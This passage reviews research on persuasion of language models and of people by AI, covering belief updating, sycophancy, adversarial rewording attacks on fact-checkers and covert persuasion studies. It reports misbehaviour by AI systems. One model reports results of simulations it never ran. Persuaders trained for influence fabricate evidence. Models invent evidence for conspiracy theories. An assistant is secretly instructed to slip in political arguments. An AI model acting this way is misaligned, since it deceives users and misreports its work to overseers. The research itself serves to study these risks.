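Newer models that reason before answering do much better when the prompt spells out the problem. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior, all the relevant probabilities and the results so far. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian experimenter. With reasoning, three open models from 2026 came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter.

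A harder version had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this, but without a way to run code it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could write and run code, its KL divergence from the correct posterior fell almost to zero.

None of this protects a model from a sender. Filbry and colleagues supplied the correct likelihoods and genuine results, so they tested whether models can calculate, not whether models can tell who to trust. But these artificial worlds would be useful for separating the causes of persuasion, because the researchers know the correct posterior. If a forged result moved the model's belief as far as Bayes' rule requires, and a job title or a slogan moved it further, the extra movement would be the error.

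### False arguments over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answer, which the models read over up to four turns. After each turn, the researchers asked the question separately and measured the model's belief by the probability of the first word of its answer. This method can detect when a model rejects an argument in its reply but changes its answer anyway.

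They also varied the presentation, for example by adding a note that gave the persuader a supervisory role. The table shows robustness, the percentage of general knowledge questions for which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Original arguments | From a supervisor | Politely reworded | With added statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
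| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 31.6 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 27.4 | 21.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 19.0 |

Comparing the columns helps to identify the cause. The supervisor's note added no facts about the question, yet it lowered Llama 3.3-70B's robustness by almost 14 points, which looks like misplaced trust, though it made Mistral 7B more resistant. Polite rewording made little difference to the larger models but made the two weakest much more robust, possibly because a softer argument also sounds less certain. Adding statistics, which should look like stronger evidence, usually didn't help the persuader.

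The first column is harder to interpret because it averages over logical arguments, emotional appeals, claims of credibility and plain repetition. The test included only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 percent confidence. A receiver that starts 95 percent sure needs 4.2 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and several messages from one speaker are not independent evidence. Llama 3.2-3B usually changed its answer after the first message, so its failures probably reflect misplaced trust more than reasonable updating.

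Most models were least robust on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell to 42.9 percent. Asking models to state their confidence made their beliefs erode faster. Larger models were not reliably more robust, as Qwen 2.5-7B was more robust on average than the version ten times larger. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. All six models in Huang and colleagues' test date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

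A model that ignored every argument would score 100 percent for robustness to misleading arguments, so a good test must also include true ones. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan et al., 2025) tested models with both corrective and misleading persuasion. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered 27.3 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

Suppose a model gives up 80 percent of its wrong answers when someone corrects them and 50 percent of its right answers when someone misleads it. It is then only 1.6 times as likely to change its mind when the persuader is right as when the persuader is wrong, so a change of mind provides only about 0.7 bits of evidence that the persuader was right. Even this ratio could overstate how well the model judges arguments, because it is probably less sure of its wrong answers, which makes them easier to change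 whatever the quality of the argument.

Training a persuader against a language model can make false evidence more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gave persuader models a fixed set of evidence and rewarded them only for shifting the receiver's belief. Training substantially increased how much evidence they fabricated. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a persuader trained with repeated measurements of the receiver's belief also persuaded models it had not trained on.

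That transfer suggests the persuader wasn't just exploiting a quirk of one model, but it doesn't show the cause, because different models can share errors. The fixed set of evidence is more useful for identifying the cause, because auditors can find the invented claims and researchers could then remove them to see how much of the shift remains.

### Trust in the speaker

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of who holds an opinion. Models estimated a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a person given a random first name, and with the same opinion from the user. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were culturally acceptable.

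If the reported logarithms are natural, attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third person moved Llama 3.2-1B by a further 1.16 nats, enough to raise a belief from 50 to 76 percent. The same change moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by only about 0.07 nats, enough to raise it from 50 to 52 percent. GPT-4o-mini responded more to anyone holding the opinion than to who held it, moving 0.32 nats when the opinion came from a third person.

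This comparison rules out differences in the content of the opinion as the cause of the extra shift, but it doesn't prove that all of the extra shift is flattery, because a user may know more about the situation than a stranger does. Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' final beliefs with posteriors calculated from the models' own priors and likelihoods. Those posteriors leave out the opinion, which amounts to counting it as no evidence. By this standard, deferring to the user usually increased the error of models that were already overreacting to the evidence, and reduced the error of models that were underreacting, though not because they weighed the evidence better.

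*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes five ways a user can press a model to change its answer. Four, such as claiming expertise, appeal only to the source, while the fifth adds a citation that the model cannot check. People can make claims about themselves whether or not they are true, so these claims carry little information when the speaker's interests may differ from the listener's. The paper also compares cases where the user is right with cases where the user is wrong, to separate a model that gives way too easily from one that can't tell good corrections from bad ones.

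Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on arguments from the Reddit forum that Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia also studied. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the real posters, but it scored only 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models misjudged between 41 and 46 percent of the replies.

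Longer replies and those with links did better with both people and models. Replies that introduced new vocabulary did better with people (an odds ratio of 1.15) but worse with models (0.91). Assertive words such as "certainly" helped slightly with people and had no clear effect on models. Bullet points and other formatting had almost the same small association with success for both. Signs of credibility had more effect on the models than on people, and emotional appeals had less.

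These differences don't show that the models gave credibility too much weight, since people may give it too little. Replies with links may also contain better evidence, and the researchers didn't assign links at random. The models also had to predict how someone else would react. All eight became more resistant when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster, so the results may reflect role-playing more than the models' own beliefs.

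### Rewording claims for a fact-checker

Automated fact-checkers allow a cleaner test of wording because researchers can rephrase a claim without changing whether it is true. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims in 15 persuasive styles. The fact-checker then labeled each claim true or false, either from the claim alone or with the correct evidence from Wikipedia.

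Among false claims that the fact-checker had originally labeled correctly, rewording in a randomly chosen style got about 31 percent labeled true when the fact-checker was given only the claim. When it was also given the evidence, this fell to 7 percent on one collection of claims and 4 percent on the other. If the evidence settles the question, wording should not affect the label, so the remaining failures look like errors of the third kind. On the first collection, persuasive rewording reduced accuracy with evidence from 94 to 76 percent, while neutral paraphrasing reduced it only to 91 percent.

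Appeals to authority succeeded 35 to 40 percent of the time when the fact-checker had no evidence and 4 to 7 percent when it did. Vagueness was the most effective style against a fact-checker with evidence, succeeding 38 percent of the time on the first collection. The fact-checker's response to vagueness may be partly reasonable, because a vaguer claim is true in more circumstances. Human checkers found that less than 1.5 percent of the rewritten claims had switched between true and false, but some had probably become too vague to verify.

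Rewording made the fact-checker reject more true claims when it had the evidence (39 to 45 percent) than when it didn't (22 to 30 percent). Some styles of rewording add an assertion that the evidence doesn't support, such as that everyone is celebrating the fact. A fact-checker that can only answer "true" or "false" might reasonably reject the combined claim.

An attacker who could test every version against the fact-checker and keep the most damaging one did far better, passing off 76 percent of false claims as true in the first collection and 43 percent in the second, even with the correct evidence present. Real fact-checkers must also find their own evidence, and making claims vague reduced the share of relevant articles in the top five search results by 44 to 54 percentage points, depending on the search method. Rewording a claim can therefore also control the evidence, by keeping the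 receiver from finding it.

The main fact-checker was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Two newer models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost similar amounts of accuracy, but the experiment didn't include any leading reasoning models.

### When statements and behavior change differently

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stated beliefs and behavior before and after long interactions. In one experiment, a model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, using one of five assigned techniques. The researchers then asked the receiver for its position again, and separately gave it tasks in which its choice of action implied a position. The table shows how often the stated position and the behavior changed, in percent.

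| Technique | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, behavior | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Values | 60.8 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Social norms | 62.9 | 43.9 | 22.4 | 38.9 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Endorsement by prominent people | 64.4 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 43.9 |

Presenting relevant facts changed GPT-5's stated position more often than the other techniques did, but the choice of technique had no statistically significant effect on behavior. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior changed more often than its statements. Stated beliefs mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. Measuring only stated beliefs would therefore overestimate the effect on GPT-5's actions and underestimate the effect on Claude's.

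Even the ranking of techniques depends on the measure. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values shifted its rating the most, by 35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for relevant facts.

The experiment can't establish that the 72.7 percent reflects a reasonable response to evidence. Nobody knows how many bits of evidence an argument about a moral dilemma provides, and the other techniques were nearly as effective even though they rely less on facts.

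A second experiment came closer to separating facts from framing. Models read political books and then answered survey questions. On a selected set of conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases, and the figure was the same when the 200 sentences most relevant to each question were hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But the figure was also 90 percent when Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so the relevant sentences and the remaining text were each enough alone. The researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss relevant evidence, and the remaining text may still have contained good arguments.

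## People as receivers of evidence chosen by AI systems

People have no token probabilities to measure, so researchers ask them to rate their views on a scale before and after a conversation. AI systems can shift these ratings substantially in about 15 minutes. It is less clear how much of the shift is a response to evidence, and a large field experiment suggests that most of the effect disappears in everyday use.

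### Persuasion by number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

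Leading AI models instructed to persuade by providing information raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

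To find out where the advantage came from, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only six or seven.

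This is good evidence that the amount an AI says affects how persuasive it is, because people were randomly assigned to the slower AI. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves cause the effect, since the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the practiced debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive.

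Extra claims also had diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect by a little over 40 percent, far less than if each claim had counted as separate, equally strong evidence. Discounting the extra claims is sensible up to a point, because claims overlap and all depend on trust in the same source. But a strategic receiver might not have moved any further, just as a longer list of heads can add nothing in the coin example.

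The claims also did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied. AI persuasion in these experiments therefore seems to work largely through apparent evidence, which people can't check while they are talking.

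The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI explained what a donation would achieve and increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 7 pence.

None of these results can be converted into bits, because agreement with a policy depends partly on values. A person who rates their agreement at 70 out of 100 is not saying that the policy has a 70 percent chance of being true.

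### Conspiracy theories, in bits

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a scale much closer to a probability. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

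The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, the average rating rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against the theory, the rating fell by 12.1. If we treat the ratings as probabilities and start from the initial average of 55, these shifts equal 0.84 bits of evidence for the theory and 0.70 bits against it, each about as much as Alice would get from three fives.

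The table gives the other results under the same assumption. The last column shows how many of the model's claims a separate AI fact-checker rated false when the model argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points (0.84 bits) | −12.1 points (0.70 bits) | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 (0.73) | −12.9 (0.75) | 22.8% |
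| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 (0.27) | −11.0 (0.64) | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 (1.6) | −17.1 (1.0) | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 (1.4) | −18.5 (1.1) | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 (1.0) | −25.3 (1.5) | 88.6% |

These figures describe the shift in the average rating, which can differ from the average of each person's shift. Suppose two people start at 50, and one moves to 99 while the other stays at 50. The average rating rises to 74.5, a shift of 1.5 bits. But the first person moved by 6.6 bits and the second by none, so the average shift is 3.3 bits.

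Individual shifts can be very large. One participant was initially 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's rating rose to 99, a shift of 6.7 bits. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, and the rating fell to 10, a shift of 9.8 bits. The decimals mean little, because near the end of the scale moving from 98 to 99 is a shift of about one bit, and few people can place a slider that precisely.

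In the first experiment, the rise and fall in belief nearly cancel, as the average rule requires of someone who thinks either argument equally likely. This doesn't establish that the responses were reasonable. The side the model took depended only on the random draw, so a receiver who knew that would learn nothing from its confident support for a theory. They would change their belief only if the case was better or worse than they would expect from a skilled advocate who was free to lie. Most of the participants' theories were false, but on average the participants still moved toward whichever side the model argued.

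People who said they trusted AI moved further in both directions, so trust mattered here as it did for Ben and Clara. Frequent users of AI moved less. People were more cautious about what they would repeat. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories cut the share of participants who would publish a post in favor by 24 percentage points. Arguing for them raised it by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, and neither of the two largest increases was statistically significant.

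### The effect of an accuracy instruction

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Its persuasive effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed.

The instruction to tell the truth made the model less effective at promoting the theory in two ways. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, the model didn't really try and often argued against it instead. These participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations belief rose by roughly 8 points, so the model's arguments were also weaker than without the instruction.

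The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the accuracy instruction was tested on a separately recruited group that was about 11 years younger on average. But the debunking conversations were about equally effective in both groups, so a general difference in how easily people change their minds probably doesn't explain the result.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like a model with this instruction, even without being given it. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Belief fell by 14 points, and only 3.6 percent of its claims were false. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always complied. Among those three, the model with the fewest false claims raised belief the most, so lying more did not make a model more persuasive, though the models differ in many other ways.

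Corrections also worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the AI argue for a theory then learned that it might have used false information, and a second AI conversation rebutted its claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. A strategic receiver could reasonably end up below their starting belief, because a persuader who has to fabricate evidence probably has little real evidence to offer. But the correction also included new arguments against the theory, and these alone may explain the extra fall.

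### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and other standard features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the test began.

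For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant that was secretly instructed to add a sentence or two against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. The rest had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside a survey.

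The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points) for the single open conversation. The smaller effect is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost exactly 0 to 0.069. There was no detectable effect in any of the seven weekly surveys.

### Why the effect was ten times smaller

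Part of the answer is that many people never received the message. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had chosen it as a subject that comes up naturally when people talk about work and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share who had seen one to 60 percent by the end.

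Dividing the effect by the increase in the share of people who encountered the assistant's argument gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those people. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

Time probably explains some of the rest. Participants rated their views minutes after the open conversation, but often weeks after a hidden argument. Among people who had an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still only two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. (These people were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide.)

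Other results suggest that the effects of a conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier test on Velez and colleagues' platform, people were asked to discuss social media with an assistant that praised it. The assistant shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the open conversation but cancelled it because the hidden effect was very small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

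People are not ideal receivers. A Bayesian receiver keeps its posterior even if it forgets the evidence, and only new evidence can move it back. In people, the change in belief may fade because they have since met opposing arguments, or because they form a new opinion each time someone asks, based on values that the conversation didn't change.

The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that volume matters. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to help. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.8 for those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This makes sense because a repeated argument adds little new evidence, but a difference of about one brief conversation is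 a weak test of whether repetition helps.

The open chatbot moved participants ten times as far as the hidden instruction did, even though they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chatbot for seeming to try to persuade them. Recognizing the persuader's aim didn't cancel the effect of a long, well-argued message. The hidden instruction also didn't go entirely unnoticed, since participants whose assistant had it found the assistant slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

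Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracy. That seems right for a general-purpose assistant with a discreet instruction about one topic. The experimental results are a better guide when a conversation is about the disputed question from the start, as when someone texts with a campaign's chatbot or asks an assistant about a ballot measure. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it raise the subject more often, with a greater risk of being noticed.

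### Votes are not probabilities

Velez and colleagues also expressed their results as votes, counting anyone who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" and everyone else, including the undecided, as a "no". The open conversation moved a net 21 percent of votes in the intended direction, and the hidden instruction moved 1 percent (too few to distinguish from zero).

A change of 21 percentage points in a share of votes can't be converted to bits the way a rise in one person's belief from 40 to 61 percent can (about 1.2 bits), because the share also depends on how many people started near the dividing line. Suppose 100 people all think a claim is 45 percent likely, and each will say "yes" above 50 percent. A message carrying 0.58 bits of evidence raises them all to 55 percent, and the share saying "yes" goes from 0 to 100 percent. If they had all started at 10 percent, a message five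 times as strong would raise them to 45 percent and change no answers.

In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the participants who at first opposed the policy they discussed supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various kinds of human persuader. These percentages count the people who switched sides, not how convinced a typical opponent became. Many may have crossed the midpoint with only a small change in opinion, while others didn't move.

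### Following a belief turn by turn

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a system called PersuasionTrace that asks people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5, which tried to persuade them and was allowed to lie. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation can't show which message changed someone's mind.

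In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid". Moore and colleagues sorted them into two groups by how their views changed over time. One group of 44 people barely moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side. The other 40 people moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending an average of 44 points closer.

The method would have produced two groups from almost any data, and these differ mainly in how far people moved, so they may be two halves of a continuous range. The drift back is more interesting because GPT-5 was still arguing for the same side, so a naive receiver should have kept moving towards it. People may have overreacted at first, or they may have expected better arguments and believed the claim less when none came, as in the weak evidence effect. Some of the drift could also be chance, because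 unusually high ratings tend to be followed by lower ones.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person to persuade. Its beliefs form a Bayesian network, in which the statement under discussion depends on up to four related beliefs, such as whether social media shortens attention spans. A language model splits each of the persuader's messages into at most five claims and rates each one. A claim that favors the persuader's side then changes the odds of a related belief by the factor

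likelihood ratio = 1 + f × u

Here u measures how clearly the claim supports the persuader's side, and f combines its relevance with how well its style suits this person, who may respond to logic, emotion or authority. With an f of 0.3 and a u of 0.8, the ratio is 1.24, or 0.31 bits. Neither f nor u can exceed 1, so no claim can add more than one bit to a belief. The change then spreads through the network, and a language model writes the simulated person's reply.

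The update has a Bayesian form, but its weights are not derived from how probable the claim would be if the belief were true or false. It also does not account for why the persuader chose that claim. The model describes how people respond to arguments, not how they should respond.

GPT-5.4, acting as judge, scored conversations from 0 to 100 for how human the receiver seemed. The simulated person scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and a language model told to play the part 64.7. A direct comparison with people's reported beliefs was much less decisive. When the simulated person started from the same beliefs as a real participant, its average error was 14.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.5 for the plain language model. Predicting from other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 15.1. Moore and colleagues treat these small gaps as a pilot result.

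The two simulations differed more when the persuader only repeated that the statement was true, or false. Compared with GPT-5's real arguments, repetition moved the plain language model 7.6 points more and the simulated person 6.9 points less. No human took this test, so it reasonably assumes that people would not be persuaded by repetition alone. If that is right, training a persuader against an ordinary language model risks teaching it tricks that work only on language models.

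### Selective but true evidence

The accuracy instruction reduced the model's ability to mislead but did not remove it. Costello and colleagues suspect that the model was choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out their context. In each of the first three experiments, belief in the conspiracy theory rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

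This fits the theory of selective disclosure but doesn't prove that selection caused the rise. Nobody assigned conversations to be accurate, so the accurate ones may have differed from the others in other ways, such as which theory was discussed. A conversation that is accurate overall can also contain one false claim that causes most of the rise.

A more basic difficulty is that fact-checkers rate the model's statements, so their ratings don't measure which relevant facts it left out. No one has a complete list of the relevant facts about a topic such as the moon landing, so no one can divide the 4.6 points into a fair response to true facts, a failure to allow for missing facts, and the effect of confident wording.

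Hackenburg and colleagues' results have the same gap, because they counted claims and checked their accuracy but did not vary how the persuader chose them. A test of selection could use a fixed pool of true facts, where the researchers know what conclusion the full pool supports. One group would see a random sample, a second would see an AI's selection, and a third would see the same selection and learn how the AI had made it. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much the AI's selection shifts beliefs, and comparing the last two would show whether people can discount it when they know how it was made.
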